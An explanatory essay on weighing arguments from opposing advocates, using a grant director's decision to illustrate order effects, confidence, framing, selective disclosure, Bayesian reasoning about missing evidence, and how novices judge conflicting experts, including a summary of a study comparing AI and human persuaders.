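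Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe the prediction as applying to people who give an estimate after each item. This condition seems to matter. Qiao and Lagnado had 159 people judge a defendant's guilt, and found recency among those who judged step by step but no order effect among those who judged only at the end. Kerstholt and Jackson had earlier found a similar difference, although people who judged at the end also showed recency if they had received background information.

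So the director should take notes while the teams are speaking, but not keep a running score. Once both have finished, she should revise her written first estimate. This won't protect her completely. Many of the people who judged Hans gave no opinion until the end, and what they heard last still influenced them.

### Sounding sure

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates that roughly matched the results, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence also affected how many of his predictions they thought had been right. Price and Stone call this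 the confidence heuristic, in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

The shortcut can mislead the director. Suppose two advisers each recommend ten programmes. The first gives every programme a 70% chance of success and the second gives every programme 95%, but each adviser has seven successes. If the director funds only programmes with at least a 90% chance, she will fund all ten of the second adviser's programmes and none of the first's. Three of those ten will fail, when she expected no more than one failure.

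Confidence also sways decisions in court. Engel's survey of experiments on judges cites a pooled analysis in which guilty verdicts were substantially more likely when eyewitnesses expressed more confidence. Experts' statements carried more weight in words than in numbers, and admitting the limits of a finding had no measurable effect.

The advantage of confidence can reverse when somebody exposes a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people read testimony that turned out to contain an error. The error damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about the mistaken detail than when they had been unsure of it, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible than a confident one.

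People apparently trust a confident speaker until they have a reason not to, and in a hearing the other team has a motive to give them one. The director can make such a reason easier to find by asking each team for a few predictions she can check soon, with a probability for each. If the analyst is 95% sure that next month's wage bill will exceed $40,000 and only 60% sure that two employees will resign, the director will soon have some evidence of how well the analyst's confidence matches events.

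### Gains, losses and harsh critics

Describing a choice in terms of losses can change what people choose. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safe option would "save 200 people", 72% chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same option was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22% chose it.

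The fund's teams can use framing to sway the decision. Suppose 600 families face eviction. Paying their rent directly would keep 200 of them housed, while the programme has a one-third chance of keeping all 600 housed and a two-thirds chance of helping nobody. An advocate of the programme will say that direct payments abandon 400 families, and a critic will say that they rescue 200. Both statements are true. Engel's survey finds that professional judges are also susceptible to this kind of framing.

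Detail has a similar effect. In an experiment that the survey cites, lawyers judged possibilities more probable when the descriptions were fuller. A critic who says that costs may double because of overtime, recruitment and rent may therefore sound more likely to be right than one who says only that costs may double, although the second claim covers every possible cause. Mentioning any number can also pull an estimate towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. People also sometimes treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it, so an advocate who honestly reports a small benefit may do worse than one who says nothing.

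Critics may have a further advantage. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile gave people excerpts from favourable and unfavourable book reviews. They liked the harsh reviewers less but rated them as more intelligent, competent and expert, even where independent judges had considered the favourable review better written and more forceful. The study measured opinions of the reviewers, so it doesn't show that readers believed the harsh reviews. But a director may give critics too much credit if she relies on whoever seems cleverest, or too little if she relies on people she likes.

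### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, measured how far a persuader can sway people when nobody argues the other side. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, published the results in June 2026 and added a follow-up survey in September.

In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the effect of a non-political chat.

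| Persuader | Extra agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. No human persuader beat the AI systems' average by more than chance would explain. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person.

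The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI systems did no better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to roughly human length and speed. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

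Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. That comparison covers only 13 group averages, and groups that made more claims probably also made more accurate ones, so it can't show by itself that accuracy is irrelevant. People also seemed unable to recognise inaccurate claims, because the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

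These results suggest the director should worry less about a moving story than about a very long list of facts. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on information. Confident language didn't explain the AI systems' advantage either. If one of the fund's teams uses an AI system to produce 40 claims overnight and the other has time to check only 12, the director may mistake the difference for a stronger case.

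In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

Among people who answered the follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Postponing a decision might therefore weaken a skilled speaker's influence, although people also forget sound arguments.

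### Whether good reasons persuade

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber take a more hopeful view of persuasion. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. In their account, people are biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, because they can leave others to find the flaws, but they are more demanding when they judge other people's arguments, as long as they want to know the truth. If so, a persuasive case will often be a good one, and a director who tries to resist persuasion will throw away information.

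Their best evidence comes from logic puzzles. In one, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, someone must turn over A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number could break it. Only about one person in ten gets this right alone. When David Moshman and Molly Geil had students solve such a problem in groups in 1998, about three quarters of the groups got it right. In many cases, a student who understood the answer could explain it to the others.

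This result depends on the listener being able to check the reasoning. Anyone who has heard why the 7 matters can see that it does. The participants who talked to Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders had no such check on whether a claim about British policy was true, had little to lose by being wrong, and heard from no opponent who might have pointed out mistakes. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Persuasion tracks truth well when the listener can follow each step and cares about the answer, and much less well when she can only count the claims. (Researchers have also tested this with AI debaters, using questions with known answers.)

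Being persuaded gives the director evidence that a proposal is sound, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. Suppose an ordinary team would convince her 60% of the time when its proposal is sound and 30% when it isn't. The ratio is 2, so being convinced should raise her estimate that the proposal is sound from 40% to 57%. A more skilled team might convince her 90% of the time with a sound proposal and 75% with an unsound one. Its ratio is only 1.2, so being convinced should raise her estimate from 40% to only 44%. The skilled team's success is weaker evidence because the team would often convince her even if its proposal were unsound.

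In the fund's dispute, the director can check the claim about staff costs by going through the budget line by line, much as the students checked the cards. If the argument holds up, she should let it persuade her. She can't check in the same way whether the pilot staff were unusually keen, and on that question she may mistake a skilled debater for an expert.

### Making the presentations comparable

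The simplest precaution is to have both teams submit written briefs before anyone speaks. The director can then reread the first brief after finishing the second, which the people judging Hans couldn't do. Writing also removes incidental problems with delivery. In an experiment that Engel's survey cites, poor audio made witnesses on video seem less credible. But a brief without a length limit still favors the team that makes more claims, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that advantage in conversations held entirely in writing.

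A common template can deal with this. The director might allow each team two pages and up to five main claims, and ask for

- a source for each claim,
- results stated both ways, as in "four sites met their targets and six missed",
- probabilities in numbers, where the team can give them,
- the strongest point on the other side, with a reply.

The last item comes from Insko's finding that a side gained an advantage when only it answered the opposing evidence. If both teams have to answer, neither gets that advantage. Nobody seems to have tested this exact template. Its limit of five claims is unfair to a team with eight good ones, so the director should let teams attach further evidence for her to read afterwards.

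The belief-adjustment model suggests that alternating the speakers reduces order effects much more when each side's case is divided into small points. If the advocates and critics each give a long speech and then each give another just as strong, whoever speaks last still has the advantage. In the earlier example, a second pair of points moves the director's belief from 0.375 up to about 0.69 and then down to 0.34. The following figures assume that each team has five points, each with a strength of 0.2, and that the director starts at 0.5 and adjusts after each point.

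| Arrangement | Critics speak last | Advocates speak last |
|---|---|---|
| One team makes all five points, then the other does | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| The teams alternate, one point at a time | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The correct answer is 0.5 throughout, and alternating point by point cuts the gap between the two orders from about 0.45 to 0.10. The director can do this by hearing both teams on staff costs before moving on to the comparison group, and switching which team goes first with each new issue. She could also ask a colleague to read the briefs in the opposite order. If she and the colleague end at 0.375 and 0.625, as in the first example, their average is 0.5.

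Alternation does less to counter a first impression that shapes everything after it. To address that, Spottswood proposes that trials open with a neutral statement of the dispute instead of speeches by the two sides, and that neutral witnesses testify before strongly partisan ones. He wanted a few American courts to test the idea before anyone adopted it widely. At the fund, the analyst could open the hearing by going through the table of ten sites and listing the questions the teams disagree about.

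### Estimating the effect of skill

The director can measure what remains of one team's advantage by having the teams swap sides. Suppose her estimate is 0.75 after team A argues for the programme and team B against it, and 0.45 after they swap. Team A seems more persuasive, since her estimate shifts towards whichever side that team argues.

To separate the merits of the case from the difference in skill, she can convert the probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, multiplying by a likelihood ratio becomes addition. If merit $m$ and team A's extra skill $d$ simply add up, then

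$$m + d = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad m - d = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx -0.20$$

The average of the two results gives $m \approx 0.45$, or a probability of about 0.61. This is her estimate with the difference in skill removed, and it already includes her prior. Half the distance between the results gives $d \approx 0.65$, which means that team A's skill nearly doubles the odds she gives to whatever it argues for. If she had heard only the first debate, she would have put the probability at 0.75, and with a burden of proof of 70%, she would have paid the $2 million because the more skilled team argued for it.

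The speaking order can bias the calculation. If the critics speak last in both debates, any advantage from the last word helps them twice and lowers the 0.61. Team A should therefore speak first both times, so that the last word helps the critics in one debate and the advocates in the other, and the two effects cancel in the average.

The assumption that merit and skill add together is unproven. A team may be much better at attacking a proposal than at defending one, and a sincere critic may argue badly for a programme she distrusts. If both teams argue better for what they believe, and by the same amount, this effect also cancels out, but the director cannot confirm that the amounts are equal. The director will also remember the first debate during the second. A colleague who missed the first could judge the second, but she and the director might then disagree for reasons unrelated to the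 teams.

A second debate takes time, so it makes sense mainly for large decisions, or when one team is obviously more skilled than the other. For a smaller grant, the teams could exchange two-page briefs and rewrite them for the opposite side.

Swapping sides also can't remove an advantage that comes from the side rather than the team. If people who criticise a programme always seem cleverer than people who defend it, as Amabile's reviewers did, whichever team is criticising will benefit, and 0.61 will be too low. The template offers some protection because it requires both teams to state the case against their own position.

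## Weighing evidence that each side has selected

Both teams can follow the director's template exactly and still choose which facts to include. The advocates present three sites that met their targets and the critics three that missed, and every sentence in both briefs may be true. At the fund, the analyst's table of all ten sites would reveal this selection. Most disputes have no such table, so suppose for now that the director must rely on the hearing alone.

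### Hearing half a case

People who know they have heard only one side still lean towards it. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) showed this with students and six short legal cases. In one, a union representative called David Thornton visits a drugstore and talks to employees on the shop floor, as he has done for three years. A manager tells him to see them in a back room during their breaks. The union contract allows the store to demand this, but it never has before. Thornton refuses, the manager calls the police and has him handcuffed, and he later sues for false arrest.

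The first experiment had 137 participants. Some acted as jurors: they read a summary of each case and both sides' arguments, then voted. The others read the summary, either alone or with one side's arguments, and guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. Brenner and colleagues made guessing as easy as they could by repeatedly reminding the students that the jurors had read both sides and by using arguments that added no facts to the summary. Anyone could therefore have worked out roughly what the missing side would say.

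Students guessed an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's. The jurors' guesses about how other jurors had voted averaged 11.3.

Everyone also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide after one side's arguments and 11.1 after both, so people who had read only one side were slightly more confident, but they weren't more accurate. Students who had read only the plaintiff's side made larger errors than the jurors, who had read both, and those who had read only the defendant's side did about as well as the jurors. This is probably because one side's arguments form a consistent story, which gives people confidence even when it is incomplete.

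A second experiment checked that voting first hadn't changed the jurors' predictions. In the third, 203 students watched actors deliver each side's case for nearly four minutes, and the gap widened to 12.6 votes versus 7.7. One-sided arguments had the most influence when the jurors were evenly divided and both sides were persuasive, which is also when a decision-maker most needs a hearing.

The last experiment, with 149 students, tested a remedy. Before predicting the vote, half of them marked whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read, without having to think of any actual arguments. The gap between the two one-sided predictions was 7.1 votes among students who didn't do this and 2.7 among those who did. On average they expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to come more from not thinking about the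 other side than from underrating it.

The participants were students guessing other students' votes with nothing at stake, and the difference in confidence was small. But the remedy takes ten seconds, and the director can use it in the break after the first team has spoken or whenever she receives a memo that nobody has answered.

### Silence as evidence

If the director knows that a team leaves out whatever hurts it, she can treat each omission as evidence. Suppose one site rehoused 20, 40, 60 or 80 of its 100 families, with each number equally likely, and only the advocates know which. They can withhold the figure but can't make one up, because she could check it.

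If the director took silence to mean an average result of 50, advocates with a 60 or an 80 would show her the figure. Silence would then mean 20 or 40, which averages 30, so advocates with a 40 would show theirs too. Only advocates with a 20 would stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. A director who understands this assumes the worst about anything the advocates leave out, so they gain nothing by leaving it out.

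Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when a decision-maker can rely on what an interested party tells her. If she reasons strategically, and knows both which facts are relevant and what the party wants, she may not need an opponent. These conditions are hard to meet. For example, a director who didn't know that the site had counted its rehoused families wouldn't notice that the number was missing.

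Opposition can protect a director who believes whatever she sees. If the advocates leave her with too high an opinion of the site, or the critics with too low a one, the other side will show her the figure. She then learns the truth without inferring anything from silence. For this to work, according to Gentzkow and Kamenica, some party must want her to know the truth, whatever it is. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can reduce or even remove the need for scepticism and background knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

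As Damaška pointed out, opposition gives no protection when both teams want to keep the same fact quiet. It also requires that both teams have the facts and can show them at little cost. Kartik and colleagues, in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, find that when disclosing a verifiable fact is costly, parties may disclose less because they expect others to disclose more, and a listener can end up worse off when there are more parties. At the fund, two critics might each know the true wage bill and each leave the other to write it up. The director can prevent that by making one named person responsible for each question.

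*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) reaches a more optimistic result about juries. The jurors in its model start out biased and mistake selected evidence for a random sample, yet they still make the decision that full information would support, provided both litigants choose to produce evidence. To see how this can happen, suppose the programme helped 70% of families, and each team interviews 20 families at random and reports only the ones that suit its case. The advocates will report about 14 families and the critics about 6, so a director who just counts them will get about 70%. This works only if both teams search equally hard, and in the experiment by Lind and colleagues the side with the weaker facts searched harder.

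### When a team may not know the answer

Unravelling also assumes that the advocates have the figure. If they might not have it, they can hide a bad result by pretending to be ignorant. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) considers an arbitrator who sets compensation using facts that the two parties submit. The arbitrator can verify those facts but not how much else each party knows, and Shin concludes that the unravelling argument then fails.

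Silence still has some value as evidence. Suppose half of all sites succeed and the advocates know a particular site's result with probability $q$. They always report a success and never report a failure. If the site failed, they will certainly be silent. If it succeeded, they will be silent only when they don't know, which has probability $1-q$. So

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{1}{1+(1-q)} = \frac{1}{2-q}$$

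This is 100% if the advocates always know the result, 91% if they know it nine times in ten, and 67% if they know it half the time.

Suppose there are also critics, who report failures but never successes. The critics know the result 30% of the time, and the advocates know it 90% of the time. If neither team mentions the site, it probably failed. Both teams would be silent about a success only if the advocates didn't know the result, which happens 10% of the time, and about a failure only if the critics didn't know it, which happens 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 7 in favor of failure, so the site failed with probability 7/8, or 87.5%.

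Shin's later paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), compares hearings in which each side presents its evidence with an arbitrator's own investigation. In his model, the hearing is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. This is because the arbitrator can learn from seemingly inconclusive hearings by allocating the burden of proof well.

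The same example shows how. A director who investigated alone, and was as well informed as the two teams on average, would find the result 60% of the time. She would have to guess the rest of the time and would be wrong about half of those sites, or 20% of all sites. At the hearing, she can put the burden on the advocates and treat any unmentioned site as a failure. She will be wrong only when a site succeeded and the advocates didn't know:

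$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$

If she instead put the burden of proof on the critics and treated unmentioned sites as successes, she would be wrong 35% of the time. The hearing therefore beats her own investigation only if she knows which team is better informed.

In a 1996 draft of the paper, Shin traces the result to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before. In the example, raising the advocates' chance of knowing from 90% to 100% would prevent all the mistakes, while raising the critics' from 30% to 60% would prevent none, because the director would still treat silence as failure. In this simplified version, two teams that each knew 60% of the results would do no better than the director on her own.

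That seems to conflict with George's advice to give both sides similar resources. But George worried about advisers who win through rank and skill, whereas Shin's parties can only submit facts that the arbitrator can verify. The director should still give both teams the records. If one team knows much more anyway because it ran the sites, she should expect that team to produce the proof.

### Three good sites and three bad ones

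For the fund's hearing, suppose that a site succeeds, meaning it meets its target, with probability 0.7 if the programme works and 0.4 if it doesn't, and that the sites' results are independent given whether it works. The director's prior probability that the programme works is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. She hears about three sites that succeeded and three that failed.

If she treats these six as a random sample, each success has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and each failure has a ratio of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Multiplying gives

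$$1.75^3 \times 0.5^3 = 5.36 \times 0.125 \approx 0.67$$

The posterior odds are 2/3 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45, which is a probability of 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31.

But the six aren't a random sample. The advocates will show three successes whenever there are at least three among the ten sites, and the critics will do the same with failures. All she has learned is that the number of successes is somewhere between three and seven. To find the likelihood ratio for that, she needs the probability of each number, which for $k$ successes is

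$$\binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

where $p$ is 0.7 or 0.4 and the first term counts the ways of choosing $k$ sites out of ten.

| Sites that succeeded | Probability if the programme works | Probability if it doesn't | Posterior if she knew this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.215 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.251 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.267 | 0.042 | 0.81 |
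| Anything from 3 to 7 | 0.616 | 0.820 | 0.33 |

The last row gives a likelihood ratio of 0.616/0.820 ≈ 0.75, posterior odds of 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5, and a probability of about 0.33.

If she knew that seven sites had succeeded, the ratio would be 1.75⁷ × 0.5³ ≈ 6.28. Her odds would be about 4.19, and the probability 0.81. If she knew that only three had succeeded, the ratio would be 1.75³ × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.042. Her odds would be about 0.028, and the probability 0.03. But the hearing would be the same in both cases, with one team presenting three successes and the other three failures. The cases differ only in the four sites that neither team mentioned, which all succeeded in the first case and all failed in the second.

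Allowing for the selection only changed the answer from 0.31 to 0.33, so more careful statistics won't solve the director's problem. After the hearing, each number from three to seven has an 18% to 22% chance, and 0.33 is an average over programmes she should clearly refuse and programmes she might well fund.

Allowing for selection matters much more if the director hears only one team. Three successes and no failures, read as a random sample, would raise her probability that the programme works from 0.40 to 0.78. But at least three of the ten sites will be good 99.8% of the time if the programme works and 83% of the time if it doesn't, so the right answer is 0.44. Hearing the critics too protects a director who ignores selection from most of this mistake, since their three bad sites bring her from 0.78 down to 0.31, but she still doesn't learn how many of the ten sites succeeded.

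The figures of 0.7 and 0.4 are assumptions, and real sites are rarely independent. If three of the seven successful sites had the same unusually keen manager, perhaps they should count as one success. The ratio would then be 1.75⁵ × 0.5³ ≈ 2.05, and the probability would fall from 0.81 to 0.58.

### Asking for the whole pool

The fund could solve this problem by letting each team present up to five sites instead of three. Whatever the results, at least one team has five or fewer sites that suit it, so it can present all of them. If the critics present only three failures when they could have presented five, the director can conclude that the other seven sites succeeded. This works because she knows that there are ten sites and that both teams have seen every result.

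Often nobody outside a team knows how many results it chose from. Suppose the advocates produce a survey that would come out well 80% of the time if the programme works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 16, so a good result raises the director's estimate that the programme works from 40% to 91%. If the advocates secretly ran ten such surveys and kept the best, they would almost certainly have a good result to show if the programme works, and they would have one 40% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio then falls to about 2.5 and the estimate to 62%.

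Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse a party that publicly commits to one test, may privately run more, and discloses only the results it likes. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the party could run, and the party would gain from picking among them, the party does worse than it would if everyone knew it was bound to the announced test. An honest team therefore has its own reason to register its surveys in advance and hand over every result.

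Even a team that hides nothing can choose a flattering test. The advocates might design a lenient survey that always gives a good result when the programme works, but also gives one two times in three when it doesn't. A good result is then 1.5 times as likely if the programme works as if it doesn't, which raises the director's estimate from 40% to exactly 50%. If she needs only a 50% chance of success to fund a programme, she will reason correctly every time and still fund 80% of such programmes, although only 40% of them work. She should therefore agree with both teams on what to measure before anyone measures it.

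When the director can't get the whole pool, she should at least ask what is missing. People seldom correct properly for missing evidence on their own. Esponda and Vespa (2015), in *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, designed an experiment in which anyone who understood selection could easily correct for it. Essentially none of the participants did so optimally, although their choices were far from random. The director can ask each team in writing, "How many cases did you look at before choosing these?" and "Which of the others would your opponents have chosen?"

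### Counting arguments and sources

A long list of arguments can be weaker than a short one, because the strength of a case depends on the arguments' likelihood ratios, not on the number of arguments. Four arguments with a ratio of 1.1 each multiply to about 1.5, so a single argument with a ratio of 5 outweighs all four combined.

The opposite mistake, mentioned earlier, is to treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Brown University (2011) gives the example of a bill offering hybrid car buyers a $250 tax credit, from research on this mistake by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman. The credit is small, but that is hardly a reason to expect fewer hybrids on the road.

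A weak argument from partisans can count against their own side. If a programme's advocates choose their best three sites out of ten, and one of the three barely met its target, the other seven probably did no better. If a neutral analyst happened to mention the same site, it would count slightly in the programme's favour.

Some investors and lawyers go further and exclude whole categories of evidence. *Evidence under adversarial conditions*, a forum post that compares choosing stock-market evidence with deciding what lawyers may tell juries, defends actively ignoring a large class of information. Its example is a business fashion for companies that forget what they did yesterday, modeled on Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001. Ignoring success stories makes sense, since anyone with hundreds of companies to choose from can find one that fits almost any theory. The same is true of a story about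 one grateful family picked from several hundred. It makes much less sense to ignore a complete set of site results, whoever supplies it.

The director must also notice when several arguments come from one source. If the programme manager, a donor and a trustee each tell her that the north site did well, she may count three pieces of evidence when there is only one, because the donor and the trustee both heard it from the manager. Mayskaya (2017) describes an experiment, conducted with Li Song, in which people in a simple four-person circle appeared not to correct for repeated information. This was partly rational, since they were allowing for other people's mistakes. The director can ask each speaker where he got his information.

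### Splitting the difference

False balance means giving two sides equal weight because they had equal space, when the evidence favours one of them. A decision-maker who hears two equally long presentations can easily make this mistake by assuming the truth lies halfway between them. The risk arises in the fund's hearing because each team presents three sites whether seven of the ten succeeded or only three did. If the advocates argue for 0.81 and the critics for 0.03, the midpoint is 0.42, which isn't the right estimate for any of the five possible counts.

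Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare two ways of estimating from costly evidence. The adversarial method uses the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence each party produces, which is close to splitting the difference. The inquisitorial method uses the average of a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral, and neither method is always better in their model.

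Whether the midpoint or the average is better depends partly on how the evidence is distributed. Suppose nine sites spent between $4,000 and $6,000 per family, one spent $14,000, and the average was $6,000. The advocates cite the cheapest site, at $4,000, and the critics cite the most expensive. The midpoint is $9,000, which is 50% more than the average, because of one unusually expensive site. But if costs were spread evenly between two fixed limits, the midpoint of the extremes among ten sites would typically be about a third closer to the true centre than the average would. Unless the director has reason to think her evidence is spread that evenly, the average is safer.

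Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration. If the advocates expect the director to settle halfway between their request and the critics' figure of zero, they will ask for $4 million to get $2 million.

A single piece of evidence can create a different kind of false balance. Suppose the advocates say that a site succeeded because the programme works, and the critics say it succeeded because the staff were keen. Both explanations predict the success equally well, so the director may decide that the success supports neither. *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* reports three experiments in which people reasoned this way. This reasoning would be right if exactly one explanation had to be true, but a programme can work and also have keen staff.

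Suppose there is a 40% prior probability that the programme works and a 40% prior probability that the staff were keen, the two are independent, and the site succeeds if at least one is true. The probability of success is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. After a success, each probability rises to 0.4/0.64 = 62.5%. The critics have offered a real alternative explanation, but the site's success is still evidence that the programme works. The director needs a site with ordinary staff to separate the two explanations.

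## Whom to believe when the arguments cannot be checked

Suppose the fund does have a site with ordinary staff, where families in the programme did better than a comparison group outside it. The critics' evaluator says the comparison group is unsuitable, and the advocates' evaluator says it's fine. Both have done this work for twenty years. The director has read both memos twice, but she would have to learn a good deal of statistics to tell which evaluator is right, and she can't do that before the hearing on Thursday.

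In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) described what he called the novice/2-expert problem. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other on a subject where she has no opinion she would rely on. She is a bit like a juror listening to two eyewitnesses who disagree. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asked whether a novice can check up on experts in a similar way, without becoming an expert herself.

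### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

He listed five things a novice might look at:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- appraisals by people who certify expertise, including degrees and professional qualifications
- signs of interest or bias
- their track records

The arguments are difficult to use because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only an expert can judge. But the director can still notice who answers objections better. If the advocates' evaluator has a reply to every objection, and the critics' evaluator leaves three of those replies and two further points unanswered, the advocates' evaluator probably knows more about the question. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, which he distinguishes from skill at debating. The director infers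 from the exchange that one evaluator has more expertise, and then that this evaluator is more likely to be right. Both inferences can fail. Goldman puts much less faith in quick, smooth answers. A well-coached witness can also give them, and the confidence heuristic makes them more persuasive than they should be.

Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap doesn't show which reports were right, and companies may have chosen to sponsor research on their more promising drugs. Still, a reader who knew nothing else about two conflicting reports would have reason to prefer the one with a non-profit sponsor. Bias is harder to spot when a whole field shares it, for example when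 everyone in the field exaggerates the evidence to attract funding.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. It seems puzzling how a novice who can't judge an expert's answers could judge the expert's past ones. Goldman's solution is that a statement can be esoteric (the novice can't check it) at one time and exoteric (the novice can) later. In 2000 few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a repaired machine works.

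Correct answers are also stronger evidence of expertise when each question had more possible answers. Someone guessing at random would get five yes-or-no questions right one time in 32, but would get five questions with ten equally plausible answers each right only one time in 100,000. Once the director has verified one expert this way, she has some reason to trust the people he trained or vouches for.

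### When another supporter adds nothing

The advocates might now announce that eleven statisticians agree with them. Goldman warns against judging by numbers alone. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a novice who hears from a thousand of them learns no more than she would from the guru alone.

He shows this with likelihood ratios. Let $H$ be the claim that the comparison group is fine, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that a first and a second statistician believe it. The likelihood ratio for both of them believing it is

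$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction measures the first statistician's opinion on its own. The second compares how often the second statistician agrees when the first is right with how often he agrees when the first is wrong. For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. Agreement also adds nothing when it comes from someone who agrees only 40% of the time, whether the first statistician is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

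Suppose the director starts out 50% confident that the group is fine, and the first statistician would call it fine 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. His likelihood ratio is 4, so if he calls the group fine, her confidence rises to 80%. If a second statistician agrees, the effect on her confidence depends on how he reached his view.

| The second statistician | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Extra ratio | Director's estimate |
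|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the first blindly | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Agrees 40% of the time regardless | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Looks for flaws in the first one's reasons | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Does a separate analysis, equally reliable | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

So the advocates' eleven statisticians may be worth no more than one. If ten of them are repeating the first, and two others who worked separately think the group is unsuitable, the odds are

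$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

which is a probability of 20% that the group is fine. Eleven experts are on one side and two on the other, and the director should believe the two.

In practice she won't know these percentages. Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent unless she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often learn from the same teachers and colleagues. He concluded that when the numbers are fairly even, a novice will often have no good reason to rely on them. The director can at least ask each supporter whether he formed his view before reading the first statistician's report, and what he checked that the first one hadn't.

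### Levy's objection

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones for telling good experts from bad. But he thinks novices can't apply them well in the disputes where they most need help, because applying them already takes expertise.

Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating. In arguments about climate change, both sides have smooth replies, and a layperson can't tell which are any good. An organised side can also find people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the campaigns to cast doubt on climate science.

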